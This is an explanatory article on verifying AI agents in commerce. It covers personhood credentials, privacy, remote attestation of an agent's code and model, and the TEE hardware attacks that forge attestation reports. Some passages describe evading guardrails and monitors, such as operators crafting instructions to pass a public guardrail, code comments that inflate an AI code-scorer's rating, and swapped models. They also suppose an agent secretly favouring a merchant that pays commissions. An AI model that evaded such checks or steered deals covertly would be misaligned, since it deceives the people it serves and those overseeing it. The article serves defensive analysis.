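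A dishonest issuer could also add invented people to its list. A false personhood credential names nobody, so it has no victim who might notice and complain, as Google could when an intruder at DigiNotar obtained a certificate for google.com. Detecting the fraud therefore depends on audits of the issuer.

### World's tools and the EU wallet

The best-known system of this kind is World, formerly Worldcoin, a company co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman. Its strongest credential requires an iris scan at a device called the Orb. In March 2026 it launched AgentKit, which lets verified people delegate their proof to an agent (Snow, 2026, *Sam Altman's human verification company is now building for AI agents*). The Paypers reports that AgentKit extends x402, a protocol that lets websites charge agents small sums, and that the developer's product chief compared the arrangement to a power of attorney.

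The comparison to a power of attorney overstates what AgentKit proves. A power of attorney names the person who grants it and usually sets out what the holder may do. Dana registers her agent with AgentKit once, and the proof shows only that some unique human backs the agent, not that Dana wants to buy flour.

The search service Exa and Browserbase, which rents browsers to agents, use AgentKit where a mistake would do them very little harm. Exa's *What is AgentKit?* describes an agent that sends a request, receives a challenge, signs it with the cryptocurrency wallet its owner registered, and gets its results free. Each verified human gets 100 free requests a month across all the agents they back, so running more agents brings no extra free searches. Browserbase gives paying agents a better browser session if they have a valid proof and a standard one if they don't.

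The registered wallet also weakens the scheme's privacy. If Dana's agent signs with the same wallet at both companies, both see its address and could compare records, however well the credential hides her identity. She would need a separate wallet for each service to prevent this.

World has since opened AgentKit to individuals who use agents such as Claude Code and Codex, according to Unchained. ForkLog describes a protocol update that lets users replace keys and recover lost access, and that uses each "nullifier", World's term for a value like p, only once. Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) lists Zoom, Tinder and Shopify among World's partners but notes that the company has struggled to get everyday users to sign up. In October, World made its identity app available in more than 150 countries. EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App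 for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026) points out that users must still visit an Orb to prove they are unique humans. Those who don't can offer only a quick phone check or details from a government document.

The EU identity wallet, by contrast, starts with a named person. It is a phone app for documents such as identity cards and driving licences, which are confirmed against state registers. A login service could use it to check that the person opening the bakery's account is Dana, but she would still need a delegation credential for her agent.

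Every member state was supposed to offer a wallet by 24 December 2026. Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026) reports that three of the 27 had done so by mid-September, and Liang's *Europe’s digital ID wallets move from pilots to public rollout* (2026) reports that Romania has launched its wallet. On 2 December a Latvian official said that practically no country would meet the deadline. Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026) adds that the European Commission is still working on the certification requirements. The wallet will be optional, so the mill can't count on every customer having one.

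### What the mill needs to know about Dana

"Is there a real person behind this agent?" can mean at least three things, and evidence that settles one may be useless for another.

| What the mill needs | When it needs it | Evidence that would do | What it still can't do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some unique human | A discount on a first order | A personhood credential | Send a bill, or sue |
| This named human | An order on the bakery's account, payable in 30 days | A checked document or wallet behind the account, plus Dana's delegation | Be sure that the person at the phone was Dana |
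| Someone it can find if harm results | A new customer orders 300 specially milled sacks and cancels | An operator that accepts liability, or an intermediary that holds the customer's name | Learn the customer's name before there is a dispute |

If the agent pays 390 euros in advance for ordinary flour, the mill may need none of these.

People often confuse knowing who someone is with being able to hold them liable. A correct name isn't enough if the person has moved abroad and owns nothing a court could seize, while an anonymous customer may be easy to reach through a company that knows her. Adler and colleagues concede that many proposals for making people liable for their agents assume that the victim can identify the principal, which a personhood credential alone doesn't make possible. The credential can be suspended, but that hardly matters to a customer who never planned to come back.

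Finding the principal may not settle who is at fault, either. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that the law must first establish which AI caused a harm, which is difficult because AIs can copy, split and merge. If two copies of Dana's agent bought flour, her name doesn't show which copy had her permission.

### The privacy objection

Flanagan, who also co-wrote the personhood paper, accepts that liability is perhaps the most compelling reason to identify agents. But any information exchanged to build trust in an agent, not just an identifier, could lead to the linking of activities she warned of in December 2026. Her examples include someone who needs help with websites because of a disability, someone looking for affordable housing and someone working out whether they can afford to retire.

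Web tracking already causes this problem, but an agent's messages can also reveal the person's aims and limits, as in her airline example, and which decisions they were willing to delegate. If Dana's agent presents the same identifier to the mill, a lender and an estate agent, the three could work out that she is short of cash, needs flour by tomorrow and is thinking of giving up the shop. Each could use that in a negotiation.

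One approach is selective disclosure, which lets Dana prove a single fact from a credential and hide the rest. In a common form, the issuer combines each fact with a random value, hashes the result and signs the list of hashes. Dana's phone sends the mill one fact and its random value, and the mill checks that their hash is on the signed list. Without the random values, the mill could discover a hidden date of birth by hashing all of the about 40,000 plausible dates and comparing the results with the list. Zero-knowledge proofs can reveal even less. Biometric Update quotes World's description of an age check in which the website receives only a yes or no.

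This limits what the mill learns but doesn't by itself prevent tracking. In the hash-based form, the issuer's signature is the same each time, so two shops can recognise it. The issuer can give Dana many single-use copies, but it knows which copies are hers and could identify her if the shops shared with it what they had received. In Euronews' *One wallet, 27 systems* (2026), digital rights groups warn that the EU wallet's safeguards aren't ready and that it could make people easier to track.

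Websites may also start to ask for more. PC Gamer's *Increasingly the distinction between bots and humans is moot* quotes Cloudflare's concern that once websites can verify anonymous proofs, "what gets proven can expand". Selective disclosure also doesn't provide accountability. If the mill knows only that its customer runs a registered food business, it can turn away people who don't, but it can't identify whom to pursue for the 300 cancelled sacks.

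A pseudonym that a court can order opened is better in that respect. Dana's phone encrypts her name with an independent party's public key and proves to the mill that the encrypted name matches a valid credential. The mill stores the encrypted name but can't read it. If a court orders it, the independent party decrypts the name. The decryption key can also be split among several organisations so that no single one can open the pseudonym.

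This design comes closest to giving both sides what they want, but it gives up the strongest form of privacy. Adler and colleagues require that nobody can trace a personhood credential, even if the issuer and the services work together, whereas this one deliberately lets someone trace it. A government could pressure the key holders, or a thief could steal their keys. The name is also only as reliable as the original identity check, and few mills would go to court over 390 euros. For small orders, being able to refuse a pseudonym next time is probably more useful than being able to find out who is behind it.

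The simplest reply is to identify only the operator. The mill verifies that the request comes from Orderly, which keeps Dana's name private. Someone can still be held accountable if Orderly accepts liability for the order or a court can make it reveal the customer. This is reasonable if the operator is a large company with assets and a reputation. But Orderly sees everything Dana's agent does, so Dana has to trust it not to build the profile that Flanagan fears.

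The mill also can no longer tell Orderly's customers apart. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) describes this as a general problem in which servers see an intermediary but not the user behind it. If one customer abuses the mill's returns policy, the mill may have to restrict all of Orderly's customers. OpenID Connect already provides a partial remedy by allowing each user to have a different identifier at each service. The mill could then block the abusive customer without learning their name, though it would have to trust Orderly not to issue the same person a new identifier.

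This reply gives Dana no privacy if she runs the agent on her own laptop, because she is then the operator. In its notes on an earlier Cloudflare post, sysdesign-wiki's *Cloudflare — Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) draws a related distinction between large infrastructure such as search crawlers, which can be identified without much harm, and small clients, which have much more privacy to lose. A rule that every agent must present its operator's name would therefore do little harm to Orderly's customers, but it would expose the people who avoid companies like Orderly to keep their affairs private.

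## How remote attestation reports the code and model an agent runs

The mill may know that Orderly sent an order and that Dana approved it, but have no evidence of which program negotiated the price. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) points out that an agent can hold valid identity credentials while running a compromised model. Remote attestation is meant to provide the missing evidence by having a TEE sign a report of the code it has loaded.

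### From measurement to decision

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334), an IETF document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, divides the work among several roles. The attester is the machine that produces evidence about itself. The verifier assesses the evidence, and the relying party uses the verifier's conclusion to decide what to do. In the flour order, the attester is Orderly's server and the relying party is the mill's agent. The verifier could be a specialist company or another program on the mill's computer.

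Suppose Orderly runs Dana's agent in a TEE, and the mill wants to know what software it is dealing with before it accepts 390 euros:

1. When Orderly's machine starts, the hardware hashes the first piece of software before running it. That software hashes the next piece, and so on up to the agent program. The resulting hashes are the measurement.
2. The mill's agent sends a fresh random nonce.
3. The TEE puts the measurement and the nonce in a report and signs it with a key that the chip maker has certified.
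4. The verifier checks the signature against the chip maker's certificates. It then checks the nonce and compares the measurement with a reference value, the hash it expects from an approved version of the software.
5. The verifier sends its conclusion to the mill's agent, which applies the mill's own rules. It might accept small orders from software it doesn't recognise, for example.

Besides the chip maker, the mill now has to trust the verifier and whoever supplied the reference value.

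In this example the mill passes Orderly's evidence to the verifier during the order, which Birkholz and colleagues call the background-check model. In their passport model, Orderly takes its evidence to the verifier beforehand and shows the verifier's signed conclusion to one mill after another. Mihalcea, Sardar and colleagues note in *Security Goals and Use Cases for Integrating Remote Attestation with Secure Channel* (2026) that the passport model still works when the verifier is offline. The background-check model gives fresher information, but it also tells the verifier that Orderly and the mill are doing business. The evidence can contain enough detail about a machine to track it from one service to another. That would matter to Dana if she ran the agent on her own laptop, although some techniques let a machine prove only that it belongs to a large group.

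The nonce stops Orderly from reusing an old report. Without it, Orderly could save a report about the approved program, switch to other software and keep presenting the saved report, whose signature would still verify. A date in the report would also help, but Birkholz and colleagues note that many TEEs have no trustworthy clock. A matching nonce shows only that the hardware signed the report after the mill sent the nonce. The hashes inside may date from when the machine started, perhaps three weeks earlier, and the software could change a second after the signature. The mill can limit the time for such a change by accepting the order only within, say, a minute of sending the nonce, but it can't rule one out.

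### Tying an answer to the program that produced it

The report so far describes a machine, not a message. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, use a form of attestation that covers both. A public program f receives an input x from the user and possibly a secret input s from its operator, and it returns an answer r = f(x, s). The hardware measures f when it loads, which gives the measurement m. The program then computes a hash d of the input and the answer, and the TEE signs m and d together:

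d = Hash(x, r), σ = Sign(m, d)

For example, the mill offers flour at 400 euros (x) and the agent counters with 390 (r). The mill receives r and σ and makes three checks.

| Check | What it establishes | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| The signature on σ leads back to the platform's root of trust, such as AWS or Intel | A genuine TEE made the report | Nobody has extracted the signing key from the hardware |
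| m equals the hash that the mill computes from the published code of f | f is the program that ran | The mill, or somebody it trusts, has read the code |
| d equals the hash of the offer the mill sent and the answer it received | Nobody altered either message on the way | f hashes its real input and answer |

The last check is useless without the one before it, because a different program could have the TEE sign a hash of any text. This is why f has to be public. The input s can stay secret, so Orderly doesn't have to reveal the instructions it gives its agent.

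Jin and colleagues do not describe a separate nonce. Their program makes a new report for each input, so the mill gets much the same protection if its offer contains something unique, such as a random order number. But in their chat demonstration, the program leaves out the input x and hashes only the answer r. Someone could then take a report on the answer "Yes, we accept" and present it as the answer to a different question.

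An agent doesn't always need a new report for every message. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes that the program create a temporary key pair inside the TEE and have the report certify the public key. The program can then sign its results with the private key, which never leaves the TEE.

### Why the report must be tied to the connection

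Dana's agent may want the same kind of evidence from the mill's selling agent. Suppose an impostor gets a genuine report from the mill's server and passes it to Dana's agent as its own. The signature, measurement and nonce are all correct, but Dana's agent is negotiating with software that nobody has measured. To prevent this, the report must contain something unique to a single connection.

*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) uses a value that TLS already produces. At the start of a connection, the server picks a temporary secret y and sends the public value Y = g^y, from which the two sides derive their encryption keys. The server's report includes the hash

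b = H(Encode(role, group, Y))

where the role is "server" and the group is the type of arithmetic the two sides have agreed on. Dana's agent computes b from the Y that it received. If an impostor sends its own Y, the hashes differ. If it forwards the mill's Y, they match, but the impostor can't read the connection because it doesn't know y. The design also needs a trusted component on the server to confirm that Y came from a program inside the TEE.

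Some products have got this binding wrong. IETF's *Intra-handshake Attestation* (2026), an Internet-Draft, examines seven ways to tie a report to a connection while TLS is setting it up, and proves all seven insecure using ProVerif, a tool that analyses protocols mathematically. Cocos AI and Edgeless Systems' Contrast both used one of the seven, which combines a nonce with the server's public key. As a result, a client may accept evidence from a different machine. Cocos AI acknowledges in *Beyond the Identity Crisis* (Oina and Miladinovic) that its evidence was tied to the server's public key but not to the individual session, and reports that a new design fixes this.

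The formal proof and Cocos AI's own account give good reason to doubt the claim in *TEE Anchor* (2026), published around the same time, that binding to the server's certificate is robust. Sardar (2026), who helped find the weaknesses, compares their severity score of 7.5 out of 10 with scores of 4.2 to 5.9 for several recent flaws in the hardware itself. Sardar concludes that attested TLS is one of the weakest links in confidential computing. Such scores are a rough guide, but they suggest that buyers should ask how a product binds its reports as well as which chip it uses.

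As an alternative, IETF's *Application Layer Attestation* (2026) proposes sending the evidence after the connection is established, while still tying it to that connection. The IETF group responsible, *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)*, was still working on drafts in September 2026.

It also matters whose machine made the report. A genuine chip in a stranger's garage can produce the same measurement as one in Orderly's data centre, but the stranger can open the machine and tamper with it. *TEE Anchor* therefore proposes that an organisation vouch for its own machines, and Birkholz and colleagues suggest something similar. Mihalcea and colleagues want attestation to complement certificates rather than replace them. Without a certificate for orderly.example, the mill would know that approved software is running, but not who runs it.

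### Proof that a guardrail ran

The formula with m and d comes from an experiment with guardrails, programs that screen an agent's inputs, actions or answers for harmful or false content. An operator can advertise a guardrail but secretly leave it out to save money. Jin and colleagues put a public guardrail inside the measured program f. This program loads the operator's private agent and uses the guardrail to screen everything the agent receives and sends.

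They tested this with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can use tools and answer people on chat services such as Telegram. The agent ran in Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's TEE for its AWS cloud, and used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 as its model. One guardrail, Llama Guard 3, classified requests and answers as safe or unsafe. The other, Loki, picked out factual claims and checked them by searching the web.

To test the checks, Jin and colleagues changed a line of the guardrail's code ten times, a random byte of the report a hundred times and the agent's answer a hundred times. The checks detected every change. These tests confirm that the software compares the right values, but they don't test the hardware, which Jin and colleagues assume AWS has made and run correctly.

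| Task | Ordinary server | In the TEE | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety check with Llama Guard 3 | 0.42 s | 0.55 s | 29.7% |
| Answering the questions in the safety test | 2.05 s | 2.83 s | 38.0% |
| Fact check with Loki | 15.96 s | 20.41 s | 27.8% |
| Answering the questions in the factual test | 1.93 s | 2.41 s | 24.8% |

The reported average increase of 34% matches the mean of the two rows for the safety test. The mean of all four rows is about 30%. Making a report took another 98 milliseconds, and checking it took 5. For a flour order, only the fact check's delay of more than four seconds would be noticeable, and that check was already slow.

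The TEE cost 19.2 US cents per hour, 18.5 times as much as the 1.04 cents without it. The TEE needed a much larger server because the enclave has to hold the guardrail, its operating system and everything else it needs in memory. The difference would be much smaller if the same agent ran on two servers of equal size. The TEE would cost about 140 dollars a month, which Orderly could spread over many customers but a single bakery might not want to pay.

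The guardrails made many mistakes. Llama Guard recognised only 54% of the unsafe examples, and 41% of the examples it flagged were safe. Loki caught 81% of the false claims. Since f is public, a dishonest operator can study the guardrail and look for instructions that get past it. Jin and colleagues therefore warn against advertising a proof of guardrail as a proof of safety. In their demonstration, a Telegram user asks whether to put 20,000 dollars of savings into a newly launched crypto token, and the agent advises against it and offers an attestation. The advice is sensible, but the attestation would have looked just as convincing if the guardrail had let bad advice through.

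### The model behind an outside API

GPT-5.1 ran outside the enclave. The measured program, f, sent each prompt over the internet to an API, the interface through which a company sells access to its model, and received text in return. The code of f specifies which address it calls and which model it requests. If f also checks the server's certificate, the mill can verify that the request went to the genuine API. But the mill gets no measurement of the computer that answered, so m and d would be the same whether the company ran the right model, a newer version or a smaller one.

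The same applied to one of the guardrails. Jin and colleagues called Llama Guard through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to companies that host models. The attestation therefore proves that the program requested a safety check and used the result, but not that Llama Guard produced it.

Attestation still helps the mill against a dishonest Orderly. If Orderly advertises an expensive model, attestation can show that its program requests that model, and the mill then has to trust the company running the model instead of Orderly. That company is usually more trustworthy than an unknown operator, though it also has reasons to save money by serving a cheaper model. Without its cooperation, outsiders can only check which model it serves by running statistical tests on the answers.

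The company could close the gap by running its own servers in TEEs. Bicakci cites a Microsoft Azure service that runs a language model this way and publishes a policy listing its approved versions of the model, the surrounding software and the system prompt. Bicakci also says that Anthropic has published a technical approach to confidential inference. The mill would then need two linked reports, one from Orderly's server and one from the company that hosts the model.

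### Measuring the model too

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes Omega, a system that runs the agent and its model on the same attested machine. The main difficulty is that language models run on graphics processors (GPUs), and an ordinary TEE protects the main processor's memory but leaves the GPU's memory, which holds the model, open to whoever controls the machine. Omega uses Nvidia's H100 GPU, which has a confidential mode that protects this memory and can produce its own signed report.

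The user first verifies the platform and then sends requests:

1. Omega checks the GPU's report and sets up an encrypted link between the GPU and the main processor.
2. The user sends a nonce. The main processor, made by AMD, signs a report that contains the nonce, a hash of the GPU's report and a hash of a temporary public key.
3. The user verifies both reports and uses the temporary key to agree on an encryption key with Omega. Only the attested platform can read what the user sends from then on.
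4. When an agent runs for the first time, Omega hashes its code, the model, the rules it must follow and any adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that customise a model.
5. After each request, Omega adds hashes of the input, the user's rules and the result, and returns them in a new report.

The main processor's report contains both the GPU's report and the temporary key, so nobody can combine a genuine processor with a different GPU or move the report to another connection. If Orderly used Omega, the mill could receive a report that links the offer of 390 euros to a specific model file.

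Measuring the platform took 8.3 seconds, the model 15.6 and the agent 1.6, while each input and output added about 0.2 seconds. Omega can store the first three results, so only the first customer waits 25 seconds. Apart from measuring, each step of an agent's work took 7% longer on average on Omega than in ordinary virtual machines and 36% longer than in containers, a lighter way to separate programs. Omega was 5 to 20% faster than a design that gives each agent its own protected virtual machine.

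Omega also enforces its rules outside the model. One example rule limits an agent to a single purchase. Since the report covers the rules, the mill could confirm that Dana's agent was under such a limit. The limit would stop one copy of the agent from ordering twice, but a copy that restarts on another server would need a record of the first order for the limit to still work.

The prototype that Bodea and colleagues tested lacked two parts of the design. It had no trusted boot, which measures each layer of software at start-up, and no hardware separation to keep agents away from Omega's own code. They estimate that the separation would add at most 0.03% to the running time, so the speed figures may well hold for the complete system, but its security remains untested. They also proved mathematically that a valid report implies a genuine Omega computed the result. The proof covers the protocol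 and assumes that the hardware's reports are sound.

### When "attestation" is only a comparison

In some systems, "attestation" means something much weaker. Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, simulated eight organisations whose agents send each other requests, and tested 14 kinds of attack with five models. With no defences, 43% of the attacks failed. With certificates, this weaker attestation and rules on what agents may do, 84% failed, although Nguyen and Husain inferred some of the values in this average from how the checks work. Ordinary tasks succeeded about as often as they did without the defences.

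The attestation step compares an agent's model, tools and system prompt with an approved list. In one test, the agent's model was secretly replaced with GPT-3.5-Turbo. The comparison detected the swap in every trial, and without it the swap always went unnoticed. Tampering with the system prompt failed in all trials with the comparison and in 27% of trials without it.

All the checks for one request took about 174 microseconds, less than a thousandth of the time Omega needs to measure an input and output. Nearly all of that went into checking signatures on requests and certificates. The attestation took only 0.2 microseconds because it consists of simple comparisons inside the agent's own process, with no signed report. Nguyen and Husain argue that a signature would add nothing in the simulation, where no separate, untrusted party produces the measurement. In the flour order, Orderly is such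 a party. The models included GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, which their developers run and whose weights nobody else can hash, so the comparison must rely on how the agent was configured.

In the ATI paper's example of a request between two organisations, the organisation that answers verifies its own agent's configuration. This check could help the mill detect whether an intruder had tampered with its selling agent, but it would reveal nothing about Dana's agent.

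The software that Nguyen and Husain released comes closer to remote attestation. The caller sends a signed report of its current model, tools and prompt, and the recipient compares the report with the approved values in the caller's credential. But the caller's computer makes the report and the caller's organisation issues the credential, so a dishonest Orderly could write the same false model name in both. The paper's results come from the simulation, not from this software.

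### What a matching hash leaves open

A hash from genuine hardware is useful only if the verifier knows what was hashed. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, notes that an agent with proprietary code can prove that some code ran correctly, but attestation alone can't show that the code is trustworthy. Omega's tests used a version of Llama 3.1, whose weights are public, so anyone can download the file and compute the hash. For a closed model, the mill needs the developer to publish a reference hash. The developer could do that without revealing the weights, because nobody can reconstruct them from the hash. The mill would then know that Orderly runs the file the developer named, but it couldn't examine the file.

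Each model needs more than one approved hash. Omega's copy of Llama stored each weight in 8 bits to save memory, so its hash differs from the original's, and every update changes the hash again. Whoever maintains the list of approved hashes therefore has considerable power. Bicakci proposes signing the list and keeping it in a transparency log, and prefers that an independent body maintain it. If Orderly kept its own list, it could approve whatever it was running.

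A measurement also covers only what was present when the hardware or software took it. In Proof-of-Guardrail, the operator's agent loads after the measurement, so m is the same whether the agent is honest or dishonest. If f has a flaw that lets the agent run commands inside the enclave, the agent could bypass the guardrail. Jin and colleagues suggest letting the operator supply only text prompts, which can't run as code, but that would rule out many useful agents.

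Operators may also update an agent's model, tools and rules while a connection stays open for hours, as Jiang and Wang (2025) observe in *Dynamic Attestation for AI Agent Communication*. They want the other side to be able to request fresh evidence before any step with serious consequences. For the flour order, that would mean a new report just before payment as well as when the agents first connect. Mihalcea and colleagues caution that the agent could still change between the report and the payment, however often one checks.

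Otsuka and colleagues point out that a TEE faithfully executes whatever code it receives, and its report can't show that an agent's intentions are legitimate. The same measured model may bargain sensibly with one mill and accept an absurd price from another because it reads different messages. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) tries to address part of this problem with AEGIS, a system for agents on large shared computers. AEGIS attests whether an agent's observed actions satisfy limits derived from the job it is authorised to do. A comparable system could catch Dana's agent ordering yeast, but it would probably miss an agent that stayed within the 400 euros while always choosing the mill that paid Orderly a commission.

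### Attesting test results

If the mill can't inspect a closed model, it might accept proof of the model's test results instead. An auditor could publish the results, but the mill would have to trust that the auditor ran the test honestly and on the same model that Orderly uses. A TEE can supply evidence of both.

Jin and colleagues took the formula from the guardrail experiment from *Laminator* (Duddu and colleagues, 2024), which applies it to model evaluation. Here the program f is the test, x is the public test data, s is the secret model and r is the score. The TEE signs a report that this test, with this data, gave this score. If the signed result includes a hash of the model, the mill can later compare that hash with the one in Orderly's own report. A match means that the model in Dana's agent is the one that was tested, and nobody has to reveal the weights.

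*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl and colleagues, 2025) applies remote attestation to safety tests. According to Bicakci, its aim is to let outsiders verify that a specific model was tested under specific conditions and that nobody changed the results. Jin and colleagues also cite PAL*M, a 2026 system for large generative models.

The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* suggests a version for an agent's code. A language model inside a TEE would read the secret code, look for known weaknesses and backdoors, and give the code a score tied to its hash. The mill would then depend on the model's ability to find backdoors and to resist comments inserted in the code to raise its score.

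An attested score is harder to fake than a claim on Orderly's website, but it applies only to one exact file. If the developer retrains the model even slightly, the hash changes and somebody has to repeat the test. Jin and colleagues see an advantage in attesting guardrails, because an operator can avoid repeating a full audit by adopting a guardrail that others have already tested.

The score also describes how the model behaved in the test, without the instructions Orderly adds. A model that passed every test of fair dealing may behave differently if Orderly uses the system prompt to instruct it to favour mills that pay a commission. The report can include a hash of that prompt, but while Orderly keeps the text secret, the mill learns only whether the prompt has changed since the last order.

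## How flaws in trusted hardware have broken attestation

When the mill checks a report from Orderly's TEE, it assumes that a genuine chip signed the report and that the report accurately describes the software that loaded. Since 2018, researchers have repeatedly broken both assumptions, sometimes with inexpensive parts.

Most of the attacks target three products. Intel SGX protects a single program, called an enclave. Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares a server with others. All three are supposed to keep out the company that controls the server, even though it also controls the hypervisor, the software that runs the server's virtual machines.

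### Stolen signing keys

Someone who copies a chip's attestation key can sign a report about any software, including software that runs without protection. Foreshadow, a flaw in Intel processors disclosed in August 2018, let an attacker who could run software on the machine extract these keys from SGX. Intel issued new microcode, the low-level code inside a processor, and renewed the keys. In June 2020 another attack, SGAxe, exposed keys on machines that had all the earlier fixes. Like Foreshadow, it needed no special equipment, and Intel had to update the microcode and renew the keys again.

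Secret Network is a blockchain, a shared record kept by many independent computers, that encrypts its users' transactions. Each computer held the same master key inside an SGX enclave, so a leak from one machine could compromise privacy across the whole network. *How Stuff Gets eXposed* describes how researchers obtained the master keys of the main and test networks in 2022. The main network's key would have exposed every private transaction since the chain began, according to Blockworks' *Secret Network Crypto Transactions Not So Secret After All*.

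### A forged report for under 1,000 dollars

Intel could repair those leaks with updates because the attacks used only software. WireTap and TEE.fail, which researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue published in September and October 2025, are harder to counter. Both use an interposer, a small circuit board placed between a server's processor and its memory. The memory encryption produces the same output whenever the same data is stored in the same place, and the researchers used these repetitions to recover the keys.

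Earlier work put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues built theirs from second-hand parts for less than $1,000.

The WireTap attack broke SGX on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an analysis by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, reports that extracting a key took under 45 minutes. The WireTap researchers then presented a forged report to Secret Network's test network, which accepted their machine and gave it the master key. Secret Network said the attack threatened privacy but not funds, and that the researchers had assured it they took nothing confidential from the main network.

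TEE.fail extended the attack to newer servers with DDR5 memory, and so to TDX. Intel's attestation system gives its best rating, "UpToDate", to machines that have all the required security updates. Chuang and colleagues took a key from a machine with that rating. According to the Ritual engineer's analysis, they used it to forge a TDX report that passed with the top rating even though its measurements were nonsense. A mill that insisted on fully updated hardware would have been no safer. Comparing the measurements with approved values would have exposed this forgery, but a forger can copy those values into the report.

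The forgery also defeated checks on graphics processors (GPUs). Chuang and colleagues presented an NVIDIA attestation from another computer as their own and passed NVIDIA's checks while running programs, including an interface to a language model, outside any TEE. A stolen processor key would undermine Omega too, because Omega relies on the processor's signature to authenticate the GPU's report.

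On AMD machines, TEE.fail extracted a signing key from a program inside a protected virtual machine, without forging AMD's own reports. Stealing such a key can be enough to deceive the mill if Orderly's agent signs its messages with it.

Neither Intel nor AMD plans a fix. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) states that the research doesn't change Intel's position that these physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for offering no mitigation. Both statements appeared on the day the attack became public.

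### Genuine signatures on false reports

An attacker doesn't need the key if they can change protected memory after the chip has measured it, or change the stored measurement itself. The signature on the report is still genuine, so the mill has no sign that anything is wrong.

| Attack | Product | Access beyond control of the host's software | Parts | Guarantee lost | Maker's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
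| CacheWarp, 2023 | AMD SEV-SNP | None | None | A program's latest changes to its memory stay in place | Microcode for third-generation EPYC servers |
| BadRAM, 2024 | AMD SEV-SNP | Brief access to a memory module; sometimes none | About $10 | Memory stays private and unaltered; reports are true | Firmware before publication |
| Battering RAM, 2025 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 | Brief physical access | About $50 | Memory stays private and unaltered | No fix; out of scope |
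| StackWarp, January 2026 | AMD SEV-SNP | None | None | Programs run as written | Microcode and firmware updates |
| Fabricked, 2026 | AMD SEV-SNP on some Zen 5 chips | None | None | Memory stays private; reports are true | Firmware updates |
| DDRop, September 2026 | Intel TDX and SGX, AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | Brief physical access | $159 | Memory is current; on TDX, reports are true | Intel and AMD had advance notice |
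| Mior, November 2026 | AMD SEV-SNP | A device such as a graphics card in the server | The device | Memory stays private and unaltered; reports are true | Firmware from August, more due in December |
| Skyfall, November 2026 | AMD SEV-SNP | None | None | Secrets stay private | Microcode from August, firmware for server makers in November |

BadRAM shows that a chip maker can sometimes repair a weakness that involves physical tampering. AMD's *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing* rates its severity 5.3 out of 10 and lists fixes from August and October 2024 for one generation of servers, before the researchers published that December. But AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* announces no fix for similar attacks that require tampering with the motherboard, because they fall outside the company's published threat model, the list of attacks that the product is designed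 to resist.

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) goes further than TEE.fail in one respect, by changing what the processor reads. The memory encryption in these products doesn't guarantee that the processor is reading current data rather than old data. The researchers used this weakness to make their own virtual machine on Intel TDX report the measurement of a legitimate one. The forgery worked even with TDX's stronger, optional memory protection. The attacker needs physical access to the machine only once, for a few minutes, and does everything else in software.

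The 2026 attacks on AMD's chips matter more to the mill in some ways, because several require no physical access. A separate security processor sets up SEV-SNP's protections when a server starts. *Overview of Interconnect Corruption Attacks (XCA)*, by researchers at ETH Zurich, explains that this processor relies on the chip's internal connections to deliver its messages, although untrusted software can reconfigure those connections. The same researchers have built several attacks on that weakness, including Fabricked and Mior.

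AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* scores Fabricked at 5.9 and describes a possible loss of integrity. The Tom's Hardware account sounds more serious, reporting that a malicious cloud host could silently read protected memory and forge reports. AMD's *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access* describes a related flaw on two generations of servers that could corrupt a virtual machine's data, though AMD notes that exploiting it would take precise timing.

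Mior is unrelated to the Fabricked flaw and its fix. *Mior* (2026) calls the attack "software-only", although it also needs a device that the attacker controls, which a server's owner can easily supply. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that the researchers managed to read and change protected memory in all 1,000 attempts. In another test, a malicious virtual machine obtained attestation reports that described a harmless one. The researchers tested only one chip model, from AMD's Zen 5 generation, but consider two older generations potentially affected.

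Some attacks leave the attestation report accurate but expose the agent's private data. TDXRay, published in 2026 by researchers from UC San Diego, CISPA and Google, reconstructed users' prompts to a language model running in a virtual machine protected by TDX. If Orderly's cloud host did this to Dana's agent, the host could learn that she would pay 400 euros and could sell that information to the mill.

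### Firmware that the maker never approved

Every measurement depends on lower-level code, which the chip is supposed to load only if the chipmaker has signed it. In February 2025, Google researchers disclosed a weakness in how AMD processors check signatures on microcode. An attacker with administrator access to the host could load its own microcode and change how the processor carries out instructions inside SEV-SNP. Google had told AMD in September 2024, and AMD gave customers a fix that December. AMD also had to change the attestation so that a relying party could check for the fix.

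Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, found a worse failure in EPYC Milan, the first generation of AMD servers with SEV-SNP. They used control of the host and its stored firmware to run unapproved code on the security processor and extract the secret from which the chip derives its attestation keys. This let them forge a valid report for any firmware version. Their attack required only software, whereas other researchers who extracted such secrets from AMD chips in 2021 had to open the machine and tamper with its power supply.

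Shen and Qin gained access through a flaw that AMD had acknowledged as early as 2021, without giving technical details. They reported their working attack in January 2026, and AMD asked them to wait until 12 May to publish. In April, they reported the second weakness, which exposed the secret itself.

### When new keys help

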